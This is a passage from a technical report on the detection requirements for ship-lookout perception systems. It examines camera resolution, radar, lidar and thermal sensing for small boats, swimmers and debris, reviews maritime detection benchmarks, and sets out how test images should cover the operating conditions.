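In the Harmaja trials, Jokela and Kauvo used three zoom cameras and the network trained on vessels to test the longest range at which ships could be detected. On a clear, cold day with almost no wind, the detector found the ferry *MyStar* (50,629 gross tonnage) at about 19 kilometres in the images from all three cameras, with a confidence score of 0.38. The smallest bounding box was 7 by 11 pixels. In images from one camera, it also found the *Viking XPRS* (35,918 gross tonnage) at 20 kilometres, with a score of 0.67 and a box of 7 by 12 pixels. Jokela and Kauvo conclude that available cameras and methods can meet the detection requirements within the limits they set.

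The two detections support much less than that. The requirement for large ships is 11 nautical miles (20.4 kilometres), so both fell slightly short. That requirement applies to any ship above 5,000 gross tonnage, and the two ferries are about ten and seven times that size. A system running at a threshold of 0.5 would have discarded the *MyStar* detection. The cameras stood on land and recorded in all weathers, but only the clear-weather images were used for development and testing. The report gives no count of missed ships or false boxes. The tests show that a detector trained on vessels can pick out a very large ship near the horizon when the ship covers only about 80 pixels, but they provide no evidence about small boats.

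### How many pixels a target covers

Jokela and Kauvo derive a minimum resolution of 70 pixels per horizontal degree from the same tests. The table applies this resolution to the ranges in their list. For comparison, the last column gives the range at which each target's height spans 2 arcminutes.

| Target | Height (m) | Required range (nautical miles) | Height in the image at that range (pixels) | Range by the eyesight rule (nautical miles) |
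|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship over 5,000 gross tonnage | 10 | 11 | 2.0 | 9.3 |
| Ship over 500 gross tonnage | 5 | 8 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Small vessel | 4 | 5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Navigation buoy | 3.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Ten-metre boat | 2 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Channel marker | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Every target is one or two pixels high. The ten-metre boat covers about six pixels by one from the side and about two by one from the bow. The smallest boxes at Harmaja were seven pixels across. The listed resolution is far too low for the listed ranges, except perhaps for ships much larger than the minimum. The eyesight rule doesn't change this, because 2 arcminutes at 70 pixels per degree is only 2.3 pixels.

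Seven pixels on the shorter side is a rough guide, taken from two ships. A detector that compares successive frames may work with fewer, and detecting a low-contrast boat against waves may require more. A developer can use a smaller number after testing it on boats of the right size.

### Lens, stabilisation or a different requirement

For a two-metre-high boat to span seven pixels at 3.4 nautical miles, a camera needs about 385 pixels per degree. At that resolution, a camera 3,840 pixels wide covers 10 degrees, so a 120-degree arc needs 12 cameras. At the eyesight range of 1.9 nautical miles, seven cameras would be enough.

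In Lehtovaara and Tervo's own trial, from a stationary vessel near Helsinki in good visibility, a camera zoomed in to a 2.3-degree view could still detect a small pleasure craft at 6.8 kilometres. They had expected a human lookout to see it at about 5.8 kilometres. The camera had about 835 pixels per degree, 12 times Jokela and Kauvo's minimum. Covering 120 degrees would take more than 50 such views. One camera could sweep through them, but at one second per view, a boat closing at 25 knots would come about 0.4 miles closer before the camera returned to it. Radar detections could direct the camera, but not to a boat that the radar misses.

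A long lens also magnifies the ship's motion. If the bow pitches two degrees up and down every eight seconds, the camera swings at up to 1.6 degrees per second. At that speed, the picture moves about one pixel during a hundredth-of-a-second exposure at 70 pixels per degree, and about six at 385. Six pixels of movement smears a boat seven pixels high over nearly twice its height. The camera needs a stabilised mount or a shorter exposure to reduce this blur, but near the 400-lux limit a shorter exposure makes the picture darker and noisier. Jokela and Kauvo expect stabilisation to become harder from Beaufort 4 upwards. Past a certain point, extra magnification gains little because haze and shimmering air over the water blur distant objects.

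The other option is to change the requirement. The submitter can shorten the time by keeping an officer on the bridge, or lower the ship's speed in waters with many small boats. The submitter can also rely on radar and AIS to detect large ships, so that the developer can use the camera's pixels for small craft at two or three miles. Each of these choices adds a limit to the ship's operating envelope that the crew must keep to.

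### Wording that a tester can check

The night-vision test for high-speed craft already has the right form because it specifies a target, range, probability and level of light. The resolution behind it, IMO's *Performance standards for night vision equipment for high-speed craft*, requires the same performance while the craft rolls or pitches by up to 10 degrees. Flag states may substitute smaller targets to suit local conditions. At 70 pixels per degree, the test's black metal target would cover about ten pixels by three at 600 metres, several times as many pixels as the ten-metre boat at 3.4 miles.

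A requirement for a learned detector can follow the same pattern, with encounters as the unit and a limit on false alarms. For a ship that keeps an officer on the bridge and needs six minutes to act, it might read:

*With the ship at no more than 15 knots, in daylight above 400 lux, visibility of at least 5 nautical miles and waves up to 1 metre, the system shall report any vessel at least 10 metres long and 2 metres high, seen from any side within 60 degrees of the bow, before its range falls to 2.5 nautical miles. It shall do so in at least 99 of 100 encounters, with no more than one false alarm in four hours.*

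The figures are illustrative, but each has a source that the flag state can question. The 2.5 miles is the distance covered in six minutes at a closing speed of 25 knots. Detecting the boat at that range takes about 280 pixels per degree, or nine of the cameras above. The miss rate comes from the risk assessment. With 1,000 encounters a year, a 1% miss rate leaves ten boats that the officer, the radar or the boat's own crew must deal with, and the submitter has to show that they would. The false-alarm limit depends on how many interruptions an officer will tolerate before muting the system. The wording also makes clear that the requirement does not cover kayaks and that a 30-knot boat from ahead would leave 3.3 minutes instead of six.

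"Report" also needs a definition. Bolbot and colleagues distinguish between detecting an object, recognising its type, and identifying the individual vessel. They leave recognition and identification to the officer of the watch, but would have the system do both if the bridge is sometimes unattended. Each step generally needs more pixels than the one before, so a detection range cannot be used as a recognition range.

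No newer proposal appears to offer figures that a submitter could adopt instead. The European Commission's draft for IMO gives no values. The *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*, by the German maritime agency BSH, leaves acceptable detection scores to later discussion at IMO. BSH surveyed 26 camera systems, 15 of them with built-in object detection. It found no independent comparison of the devices on the market and warns that makers' descriptions may be biased, so a submitter cannot simply copy the best advertised range.

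In a night test in the German Bight, modelled on ISO's sea trial for night-vision equipment, BSH found that the buoy was difficult to make out on the screen, even for an observer who concentrated on it continuously. Requiring a system to be only as good as a person at a screen may therefore not be enough for safety at night.

### A person in the water

A swimmer's head is about 0.3 metres across. At 70 pixels per degree, it covers at least ten pixels only within about 120 metres, which a ship at 15 knots crosses in 16 seconds. Accepting seven pixels extends this to 172 metres and 22 seconds, which is still too little time to respond.

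Suppose the ship needs one minute to react and then 600 metres to turn clear. It must detect a swimmer's head at about 1,060 metres, where the head covers a single pixel at 70 pixels per degree. Covering seven pixels would take about 430 pixels per degree. At that resolution, an image 3,840 pixels wide would cover a strip about 160 metres wide at 1,060 metres, enough to include the ship's path. The geometry therefore allows a single long-lens camera pointed straight ahead, but a detector may not be able to use the picture because waves hide a head for much of the time. The magazine marineforum reports that existing systems cannot always distinguish a person from interference when the object covers only a few pixels. BSH and the German sea rescue service agreed in December 2024 to test better sensors at sea with real swimmers.

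Slowing down helps more reliably. At 5 knots a ship takes 67 seconds to cover the 172 metres, which may be enough for a small ferry in a harbour. On the open sea at full speed, the submitter may have to give up on avoiding people and require only that the system report anyone who passes within about 150 metres, so that the crew can turn back. That would still serve the lookout's duty to detect shipwrecked persons, but it would not protect a swimmer directly ahead.

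## Detecting small craft, people in the water and debris

A detection range calculated from closing speed and pixel count assumes that the target stays in view and looks different from the sea around it. Neither assumption is safe for small boats, swimmers or drifting objects. These also rarely transmit AIS, so a ship usually has to find them with its own sensors.

Waves can block radar, cameras and lidar, because all three need a straight line to the target. If waves are 1 metre high from trough to crest and 25 metres apart, and the sensor is 15 metres above the water, then at 500 metres a crest hides anything in the trough behind it that is less than about 0.6 metres high. A swimmer's head, 0.3 metres high, is hidden in the troughs beyond about 270 metres, or beyond about 55 metres if the sensor is only 3 metres up. Waves of that length pass every four seconds, so the target moves in and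 out of view, and any single image or radar scan may miss it.

### Small boats, kayaks and sailing craft

A radar receives a boat's echo together with the echoes of every wave in the same resolution cell, the smallest patch of sea that the radar can distinguish. With a beam one degree wide and a range resolution of 10 metres, that patch measures about 32 metres by 10 at one nautical mile. On a calm sea, the boat's echo only has to exceed the receiver's noise, and halving the boat's radar cross-section shortens its detection range by about 16%. In rough water, the same change halves the boat's echo relative to the waves, which may make it too weak to stand out from them.

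Some radars also measure the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that a target's motion causes, and use it to pick a moving boat out of the clutter. According to *Role and Integration of Image Processing Systems in Maritime Target Tracking* (2022), this works only when the boat's shift does not overlap with those of the waves. A kayak paddled at 3 knots moves about as fast as many breaking crests, and a drifting dinghy moves with the water.

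The yacht *Ouzo* was lost with her crew in August 2006. Yachting Monthly reports that Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found she had not shown up on the radars of the ferry *Pride of Bilbao*, and that the bridge team saw her only when she was very close ahead. The branch concluded that the ferry either hit the yacht or passed so close that its wash swamped or capsized her. It then commissioned the defence research company QinetiQ to test nine radar reflectors. None reached the 7.5 square metres that a draft standard required at up to 20 degrees of heel, the angle set for yachts, according to Practical Boat Owner's *MAIB / Qinetiq results available to download*. IMO's radar standard is based on the same 7.5 square metres when it gives a small vessel with a reflector a detection range of five nautical miles. A heeling yacht may therefore appear on radar only at a much shorter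 range, even with a reflector. The British guidance note *MGN 349* still advises all small craft to consider fitting the most effective reflector they can, or a device that amplifies and returns the radar signal.

Even a single boat's radar echo varies. *Small RCS Marine Surface Craft and their Radar Detection* (2009), which draws on three series of sea trials, contrasts the widely varying echoes of small craft at sea with their minimal echo in an echo-free test chamber. So a single measured cross-section is a poor guide to when radar will detect the boat.

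Other radars do better at close range. Navtech Radar's *Object detection from a small Vessel*, a manufacturer's own trial from a 6.2-metre boat, found that the radar could adequately resolve a swimmer, a kayaker and a paddleboarder at up to 250 metres. The trial shows that people and small craft return a usable echo, but it gives no count of missed passes or false alarms. *Near-Range Environmental Perception for Inland Waterway Vessels* (2024) compares car radars with lidar on a river vessel. Car radars work at 76 to 81 gigahertz and reach about 200 metres, with distance resolution in centimetres, but their small antennas produce a broad beam, which makes bearing measurements imprecise.

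Daylight cameras record a small boat's shape well when it is near. Farther off, a white hull or sail looks like a wave crest, and a kayak is a thin dark line. In *MULTIAQUA*, a data set recorded from a boat with several kinds of sensor, Muhovič and Perš (2025) note that people labelling the images struggle to tell small distant obstacles from waves, and that glare can hide even large objects. At night the camera depends on the boat's lights, but under Rule 25 of the collision regulations, a kayaker or a very small sailing boat may carry only a torch, to be shown in time to prevent a collision.

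Thermal cameras can pick up an engine, an exhaust or the people aboard. On a kayak or an inflatable without an engine, they can pick up little besides the people, because the hull takes on the temperature of the water and air. The contrast changes with the weather and the season, so Kowalski, Pałka and colleagues recorded images in separate spring, summer and autumn campaigns for *Detection of Inflatable Boats and People in Thermal Infrared* (2021). *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) points out that ripples, clouds and wakes cause false detections and misses.

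Muhovič and Perš rely on lidar not registering the water surface, so any return is likely to be an object. This holds best in calm water. In *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026), the nearest returns typically come from the shoreline, the boat's own wake or the larger wave crests. Lidar can also miss small objects because its beams spread apart with distance. The 16-beam lidar that Muhovič and Perš used has beams two degrees apart, which is 1.75 metres at 50 metres, so a kayaker sitting a metre high can fall between two of them.

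Within those distances the results are good. A method in *Robust Perception and Navigation of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in Challenging Environments* (2024) separates floating obstacles from the rest of a lidar scan with a mean intersection over union of 84%, against 19% to 26% for earlier methods. It does not need to know the type of obstacle in advance and takes about 36 milliseconds per scan. Near land, software usually masks out the shore to avoid tracking it, which also removes any boat close to the dock. Dalhaug, Stahl and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels*, drove a kayak and a day cruiser on collision paths with a prototype autonomous ferry. They built a precise lidar map of the dock and used a camera network to keep moored boats out of the map. The more accurate map improved tracking close to the shore.

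### People in the water

A swimmer has the same features that make a small boat hard to detect. The head sits low enough for waves to hide it, fills few pixels in an image, and reflects radar weakly. Most lidar beams pass above or beside it at any distance useful to a ship under way.

For cameras, light matters as much as the size of the object. In low light the camera needs a longer exposure, and movement then smears a person only a few pixels wide into the background. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026) proposes that drones use event cameras to address this. Each pixel in an event camera records changes in brightness and their exact times, instead of collecting light for a full frame. A ship's camera would face the same blur, but its lower view would contain more waves, which continually change the brightness of the whole picture.

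Most public images of swimmers also come from drones. *SeaDronesSee* (Varga, Kiefer and colleagues, 2021) contains over 54,000 frames taken from altitudes of 5 to 260 metres, at viewing angles from level to straight down. From above, a swimmer's whole body is visible against fairly even water, with no waves in the way. A camera 15 metres up on a ship views a swimmer 500 metres away at an angle of less than two degrees below horizontal, so the image shows at most a head among crests that reflect the sky. Good results on the drone images therefore do not show that a network can detect swimmers from a ship. The dataset includes the altitude and angle of each frame, so developers can at least select the low, shallow views.

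*MOBDrone* (2022), another drone data set, shows people without life jackets, because someone who falls from a large ship is unlikely to be wearing one. Connelly (2020) warns in *Enhanced Person in the Water Detection*, a U.S. Coast Guard report, that wearing a life jacket does not imply a higher probability of detection.

At close range, a thermal camera can show a person in the water clearly. *Five Reasons Maritime First Responders Need Thermal Imaging*, published by the camera maker FLIR, fairly describes a floating head at that range as a bright ball on a dark background. But a thin film of water on the head blocks infrared radiation from the skin, so the camera measures the temperature of the film, which cold water and evaporation lower. Distance reduces the contrast further. When a head fills only a tenth of a pixel, a five-degree difference shrinks to half a degree in the image, and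 the sea's apparent temperature can vary by more than that from one wave face to the next.

*The Impact of the Improved Search Object Detection on the SAR Action* (Burciu, Abramowicz-Gerigk and colleagues, 2020) describes tests from the training ship *Horizon II* in the Gulf of Gdańsk, where a thermal camera showed a life raft at 0.5 to 0.9 nautical miles. In winter the raft's thermal signature was only 1.4 to 4.4 °C, and ten people on board did not make it much easier to detect. A person's head is about a tenth as wide as a three-metre raft, so it would span as many pixels in the same camera only at about 90 to 170 metres.

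*Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* (2023) cites a minimum of five by five pixels for detecting a person with a thermal camera, provided that people are the only expected targets and false positives are not a major concern. Both conditions may hold for a rescue drone over an empty search area, but neither holds for a ship in a busy strait. *A Robust Detection Algorithm for Infrared Maritime Small and Dim Targets* describes a trade-off in detecting swimmers in infrared images, where a filter strict enough to remove strong waves may also remove the swimmer, and a looser one leaves too many waves.

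The best measured results for people come from a narrower task, detecting someone as they fall from the ship. British investigators received reports of 308 people overboard from ships, fishing vessels and recreational boats between 2015 and 2023, and 40% of them died, according to Maritime Magazines' *Safety @ Sea*. The standard for systems that detect such falls, ISO 21195 (ISO, 2020), requires a detection probability of at least 95% and no more than one false alarm a day. It specifies the test manikin, a detection zone, and tests both in a controlled environment and on board.

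Zelim and MARSS have published test results for their man-overboard detection systems. Zelim's ZOE combines thermal and daylight cameras with a learned detector. New Atlas' *New vision system trims the terror of "man overboard"* reports that it detected 97% of falls and raised one false alarm a day in a 90-day trial. The trial took place in winter on the cruise ship *Ambition*, and Lloyd's Register certified the system in April 2026. In Marine Industry News' *AI-powered MOB system gains Lloyd's Register certification after 90-day trial*, Zelim's chief executive puts the false-alarm rate considerably below the limit, which is inconsistent with one a day. COTS Journal's *MARSS completes ISO 21195 Phase 3 testing for MOBtronic man-overboard detection system* reports more than 100 test launches by day and night with no miss, which still allows a true miss rate of up to about 3%. Birds and cleaning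 work caused false alarms.

These rates do not apply to detecting a swimmer ahead of the ship. The cameras watch a fixed zone beside the hull, and a person who falls 20 metres passes through it in two seconds, on a predictable path and with the whole body visible. When a swimmer is in the ship's path, only the head is visible, several hundred metres away, and there is no comparable movement to help detect it.

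### Containers, logs and nets

Drifting debris is hard to detect mainly because so little of it is above water. A container 2.6 metres high that floats nine-tenths under water rises only 26 centimetres above the surface, so even small waves wash over it. Its flat steel top reflects most of a radar pulse away from the ship. A wooden log returns even less of the pulse. A drifting net lies mostly below the surface, where none of these sensors can reach, so they can detect only its floats.

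In a daylight image, a container's edge or a log looks like the dark front of a wave. A thermal camera is more likely to detect a dry steel top, which the sun warms and a clear night sky cools, but it is very unlikely to detect one that waves keep wet and at sea temperature. Lidar detects the object too late for most ships to avoid it, and its pulses strike a low, wet surface at a glancing angle.

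The U.S. Navy's *Active Detection of Low-Observable Surface Targets through Electro-Optical Means* (May 2026) invited companies to develop a laser sensor for detecting debris, floating mines, containers and people in the water. The Navy already has cameras across the visible and infrared bands, but it says there is "no known commercially available solution" for these targets. The reasons it gives apply equally to merchant ships. Foam and spray hide targets and can be mistaken for them, and sun glint obscures targets even in direct view. A narrow laser beam that moves in steps can miss a small object, while a beam spread into a fan puts less light on the object and so has a shorter range. Raising the power to compensate may endanger people's eyes.

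The Navy's proposed test target is a steel or iron sphere one metre across with 90% of its volume under water, which leaves a cap 20 centimetres high and 80 wide. The sensor should detect it with 98% probability at 100 to 500 metres, with no more than two false alarms a minute. That rate amounts to 2,880 a day, while the limit for systems that detect falls overboard is one a day. The Navy accepts so many because an operator with a second, narrow-view camera would check each alarm, which an officer alone on a merchant bridge could not do for a whole watch. The figures are goals, and they show how many false alarms a well-funded buyer expects to accept to find such objects.

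Most published debris detectors are designed for craft smaller than ships. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review, lists networks built for unmanned surface vessels, such as RTDETR-MARD, which combines image features at several scales to find floating debris. Such a network can learn to detect only the kinds of debris in its training images, and detecting objects of unknown class is a separate problem.

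Ships can now also learn about lost containers from mandatory reports. Since 1 January 2026, SOLAS has required the master of a ship that loses containers to report the loss to nearby ships, the nearest coastal state and the flag state, which must inform IMO, according to IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*. The report gives the position and the number lost. Lloyd's Register says it should also give the containers' size, whether they are empty, and an estimate of their drift. A master who sights a drifting container must also report it. Lloyd's Register lists the flag state among the recipients of that report, while Kaikoumu's *Mandatory Reporting of Lost Containers at Sea* lists only nearby ships and coastal states.

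A report of a lost container is a reason to take more care in that area. The crew can slow down or post another lookout, and an operator can lower the perception system's detection threshold there for a few days. The report does not give the container's current position. A container drifting at half a knot moves 12 nautical miles in a day, so if its direction is unknown, it could be anywhere within about 450 square nautical miles. The reported position may also be an estimate, since a crew may discover the loss hours later. The reporting rule produces no labelled images and does not cover logs or nets. Containers are also not the most common hazard. HFW's *SOLAS convention amendments* (2024) cites an industry survey that counted 221 lost in 2023 out of 250 million carried, the lowest number since the survey began in 2008.

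### Detection scores by object size and at night

The most comparable measurements of learned detectors come from MaCVi, a yearly workshop on maritime computer vision that runs contests on shared test images. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, in which one contest asked teams to find vessels and navigational objects in thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters. The contest used 704 images for training and 381 for testing. About 8 by 19 pixels was the median size of a navigational object, and 63.4% of all objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. For a thermal camera with a 20-degree horizontal field of view and images 640 pixels wide, a buoy one metre wide spans eight pixels at about 230 metres.

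| Entry | Average precision at 0.5 overlap | Average precision over 0.5 to 0.95 overlap | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: six networks combined | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Second: eleven networks combined | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| Third: nine sets of detections combined | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.5 |
| Organisers' single network | 0.63 | 0.31 | 32 |

Every entry detected vessels better than navigational objects, and small objects lowered every entry's score. The winner took two to three minutes to process each image, during which a boat closing at 25 knots would come about a nautical mile nearer. Its team also used the networks to label the test images and then trained on those labels. A ship's system cannot train on encounters that haven't happened yet, so the winning score probably slightly overstates performance at sea. The third entry scored nearly as well without this step and ran about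 150 times as fast.

Daylight images give a similar result. In a contest using pictures taken from small unmanned boats, entries had to outline every obstacle, including swimmers, rowing boats and paddle boards, as well as the water, sky and shore. The best method, a reference method supplied by the organisers, scored 95 out of 100 on the background and 43 on the obstacles. The detection rate was lowest for the smallest obstacles, which were also the most numerous. In another contest, the networks had to process 30 images a second on a small on-board computer, with pictures 768 pixels wide. The winner found about 70% of the moving obstacles, and about 63% of its detections were correct. It did not beat the previous year's winner on the overall score.

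These contests give a realistic idea of how often a current network misses a small object in a single image. They count objects in images, so they don't give a miss rate per encounter, and they don't score by distance.

In a contest on the *MULTIAQUA* data, where entries received daylight, thermal and lidar data together, scores fell sharply in darkness. The winner's overlap with the true outlines of moving obstacles was 79% by day and 35% at night. The second entry fell from 70% to 7%, and the third from 61% to 14%. Adding a thermal camera and lidar therefore does not necessarily make up for the lost daylight picture. The contest did not score the sensors separately, so its results cannot be used to compare a thermal camera alone with a daylight camera. The night images come from one river with city lights along part of it, and the open sea at night may be easier in some ways and harder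 in others.

The choice of network also matters, though less than the size of the target. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 detectors on images taken from a ship, in which 35% of the vessels were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, were the most accurate on small ships, but convolutional networks, which work through local patches, ran faster. Liang and colleagues labelled every vessel as "ship", partly because the small ones show too little detail to identify their type reliably.

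### Methods for tiny objects

Software often shrinks a camera image before the network processes it. Shrinking an image from 3,840 pixels wide to 960 reduces a boat 20 pixels long to five pixels. Tiling avoids this by cutting the full-size image into pieces and running the network on each. A 3,840 by 2,160 image needs 15 tiles, each 960 pixels square, if they overlap by about 100 pixels so that a boat on a seam appears whole in at least one tile. One of the networks in the thermal contest processes 15 images the size of a tile each second on an ordinary graphics card, so it would take one second per frame. Processing a frame from each of nine cameras would take nine seconds, during which a boat closing at 25 knots comes about 115 metres nearer.

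The reports from the thermal contest describe higher resolution as the most effective single way to find small objects. Tiling also produces more false alarms, because each tile is another chance for an error. If the network draws one false box per thousand passes and processes one frame a second, it will draw about four false boxes an hour on whole frames and 54 on tiles. The rate per pass may also rise, since at full size many wave crests are as large as a distant boat.

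A developer can save most of the computing time by tiling only the part of the image where small objects appear. For a camera 15 metres up, everything on the water beyond about 115 metres lies within 7.5 degrees below the horizon. At 64 pixels per degree, one row of five tiles centred on the horizon covers that band, and a single pass over the shrunken image covers the larger, nearer objects. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) applies a related idea to drones, adapting the tiling to their altitude.

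Combining several frames reduces false alarms and helps detect targets that waves hide part of the time. Suppose a detector finds a boat in half of the frames and draws a false box at a given spot in 2% of them. If the system reports an object only when it appears in at least two of five frames, it finds the boat 81% of the time and reports the false object 0.4% of the time. The frames must be far enough apart in time to differ. At three-second intervals, five frames take 12 seconds, in which a ship and a boat closing at 25 knots get about 155 metres nearer. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is not true when a patch of floating weed produces a false box in every frame, or when the network misses a boat in every frame because it cannot recognise that kind of boat.

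A network can also take several frames as input and learn from the movement. Muhovič and Perš describe how researchers reduced false detections on the water surface by extending a maritime network in this way. Large general-purpose networks that process one image at a time later outperformed these specialised ones, but they were also newer designs, so a modern network might still benefit from using several frames.

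Track-before-detect applies the same principle earlier in radar processing. Normally a radar discards echoes below a threshold and links the rest into tracks. Track-before-detect keeps the weak echoes and adds them up along possible paths, so a boat too faint to detect in any one scan can be detected over many. The trial in *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025) is a good model for the test itself. A radar on the shore of the Trondheim Fjord, about 15 metres above the water, recorded 250 scans while two boats approached and logged their satellite positions. This gave each boat's true position at every scan, which a camera trial also needs. Following every possible path takes far more computing than following a few strong echoes, and persistent wave echoes can also add up.

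Stabilising images on the horizon makes tiling and using several frames work better on a moving ship. Software finds the horizon in the image, or a motion sensor measures roll and pitch, and the program rotates and shifts each frame to keep the horizon in place. A boat then appears at nearly the same height from one frame to the next. The horizon also helps to reject false detections. In the thermal contest, the third-placed team trained a small network to find the horizon and deleted any navigational object detected above it, which raised average precision by 0.012.

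The horizon filter takes little computation, but an error in the estimated horizon can delete real targets. For a camera 15 metres up with 70 pixels per degree, the waterline of a boat 3.4 nautical miles away lies about three pixels below the horizon. If the software places the horizon four pixels too low, the filter removes that boat. In fog or darkness there may be no visible horizon, and near land the software can mistake the shoreline for it. Estimating the horizon with a motion sensor avoids those problems, but an error of 0.06 degrees shifts the line by four pixels on the same camera. A developer can leave a margin of several pixels above and below the estimated line and accept the false detections that fall within it.

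## Choosing training and test images

A score on test images is evidence of how a detector will perform on a particular ship only if the images resemble what that ship's cameras will record. Someone therefore has to show that the images cover the detector's operational design domain (ODD) and that the test images are new to the network. A coverage grid shows how well the images cover the ODD. It divides the ODD into cells, each a combination of conditions, and counts the recorded encounters in each cell.

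### Building the coverage grid

The factors in the grid are the conditions that change how a target looks. A developer might start with five of them, at these levels:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Sea state | Waves up to 0.1, 0.5, 1.25, 2.5 and 4 metres |
| Light | Full day, low sun with glare, twilight, night |
| Visibility (nautical miles) | Under 1, 1 to 2.5, 2.5 to 5, over 5 |
| Target | Large ship, fishing boat, motorboat, sailing yacht, kayak or dinghy, person in the water, buoy, debris |
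| Range (nautical miles) | Under 0.5, 0.5 to 1, 1 to 2.5, 2.5 to 5 |

These levels make 5 × 4 × 4 × 8 × 4, or 2,560 cells. Viewing angle, background and camera height also matter, but adding eight angles, three backgrounds and two heights would raise the count to 122,880, too many to fill. The developer can instead record those three factors for every encounter and check that every pair of levels from different factors, such as a kayak and a harbour background, occurs at least once. The eight factors have only 615 such pairs. This check is weaker than filling every cell because it can miss failures that occur only when three conditions coincide.

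The developer should count encounters rather than images in each cell of the grid, because ten minutes of video of one kayak contain 15,000 frames but only one kayak, on one day, in one kind of light. Range is the easiest factor to cover. A single approach from five miles to passing runs through all four range bands, so the 2,560 cells need 640 kinds of approach. Viewing angle takes more approaches to cover, because a boat on a steady collision course shows the camera the same side throughout. The developer therefore needs separate approaches for bow, beam and stern.

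Sorting encounters into cells requires data that the video does not contain. Software can calculate the sun's height from the time and position in the ship's log. Wave height can come from a nearby buoy or a weather model, and the target's range from radar or a satellite navigation receiver on a cooperating boat. Without these records, someone has to guess the sea state from the video, and waves look smaller from a camera high above the water.

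### Excluding, merging and weighting cells

Some cells are physically impossible. A daylight camera shows almost nothing in the two outer range bands when visibility is under one mile. Impossible combinations of visibility and range account for 480 cells, and the operating limits remove many more. The example requirement for vessels at least ten metres long (daylight, five miles of visibility, waves up to one metre) leaves three sea states, two kinds of light, one visibility band, four target types and four ranges, or 96 cells.

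Anything left out of the training and test images has to match a limit on the system's use that the crew observes in practice. A developer can leave out night images if the crew switches the system off at night. A shortage of kayak images does not justify leaving out kayaks, because the ship will still encounter them. If kayaks are left out anyway, the ship's documents have to state that the detector does not cover them and name who or what looks for them instead.

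Merging two cells is reasonable when there is a physical reason to expect the same performance in both and the test results agree. Cells for fishing boats and motorboats of equal size may qualify. Merging cells with different results hides the worse result. If a detector misses 2 of 200 boats in a flat calm and 6 of 20 in one-metre waves, the merged cell has a miss rate of 3.6%, while the rate in waves is 30%.

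The overall miss rate is the sum of each cell's miss rate multiplied by its share of the ship's encounters. This weighting corrects for the difference between the test set and the voyage. Suppose 80% of encounters happen in calm water, with a miss rate of 1%, and 20% in rough water, with a miss rate of 10%. The overall rate is 2.8%, but a test set with equal numbers of each would give 5.5% without weighting. Collecting images in proportion to exposure would make weighting unnecessary, but it would leave almost no images in the rare cells.

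The share of encounters in each cell is hardest to estimate for the targets that matter most. AIS records give good counts of ships but include almost no kayaks, so the developer needs harbour surveys or radar recordings and should state how uncertain the resulting estimates are. Weighted averages also hide failures on rare targets. If one encounter in a thousand is with a swimmer, a detector that misses every swimmer adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Each cell with serious consequences therefore needs its own miss-rate limit, and the number of test encounters it needs depends on the miss rate that the developer must demonstrate.

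### What the public datasets cover

Most developers begin with public images. *Video Processing from Electro-optical Sensors for Object Detection and Tracking* (2016) introduced the Singapore Maritime Dataset, filmed mostly from the shore. *ABOShips* (2021) uses video from a vessel in Turku, Finland, and *KOLOMVERSE* (2022) is a very large Korean collection. In *LaRS* (2023), Žust, Perš and Kristan combined their own recordings with online videos and the hardest scenes from older datasets. MULTIAQUA, by Muhovič and Perš, and WUTDet, by Liang and colleagues, are newer. WUTDet uses video recorded over three months from a 35-metre port supply vessel.

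| Dataset | Place and viewpoint | Images | Labels | Recorded conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Maritime Dataset | Singapore; shore, with four videos from a boat | 17,450 | Boxes, ten classes | Mostly visible light |
| ABOShips | Turku; vessel on a river and harbour route | 9,880 | Boxes, vessels and fixed objects | One image every 15 seconds |
| KOLOMVERSE | Korea; ships | 2,151,470 | Boxes, five classes | 21 environments |
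| LaRS | Lakes, rivers and seas in many countries; boats | 4,006 | Outlines, eight obstacle classes including swimmers | 19 tags, including light, reflections and water surface |
| MULTIAQUA | Small boat | 3,293 | Outlines, four classes | Day, with a separate night test |
| WUTDet | Zhoushan, China; supply vessel | 100,576 | Boxes, "ship" only | Fog, glare, low light, rain |

Night scenes are the largest gap in the available images. Of the roughly 20,000 WUTDet images set aside for validation and testing, 578 are in low light. *Neptune-X* (2025) describes a compiled set of 11,900 maritime images, of which 292 were taken at night and 2,459 from a ship. If ship views make up the same share of the night images as of the whole set, about 60 night images were taken from a ship.

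Images of heavy seas are harder to find, partly because few collections record the waves. Neither WUTDet nor *Unified Restoration-Perception Learning* (2026), a set of paired infrared and daylight images, has a rough-sea category. The paired set has categories for fog, low light and strong reflections, and defines its normal scenes as calm. Many of the images came from small craft and port vessels, which probably stay in harbour in bad weather. Liang and colleagues also removed badly blurred frames, which a ship's camera will produce most often when the ship rolls in rough seas.

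The datasets have few or no labels for rare targets. In the *Neptune-X* compilation, 72% of the about 40,500 labelled objects are ships and 618 are floating objects. AFO, one of the drone datasets that show people in the water, contains 40,000 hand-labelled people and floating objects, according to *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection in Maritime Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Imagery* (2023), but they all come from 50 videos.

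The newest public image sets have added more variety in sensors than in weather. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* lists PoLaRIS (2025), with about 360,000 frames and thermal, lidar and radar data, and SeaClips (2026), with 31,606 frames of ordinary video. It finds that most public sets still consist of colour images taken in clear weather, and that benchmarks rarely describe how degraded an image is or how far away its targets could be seen. A developer can therefore place most public images in the grid only roughly, using an object's size in pixels as a substitute for range. Public images are useful for early training and as an outside check, but the evidence for most cells has to come from the ship's own type of camera, mounted at the height used on the ship.

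### Errors that make results look better

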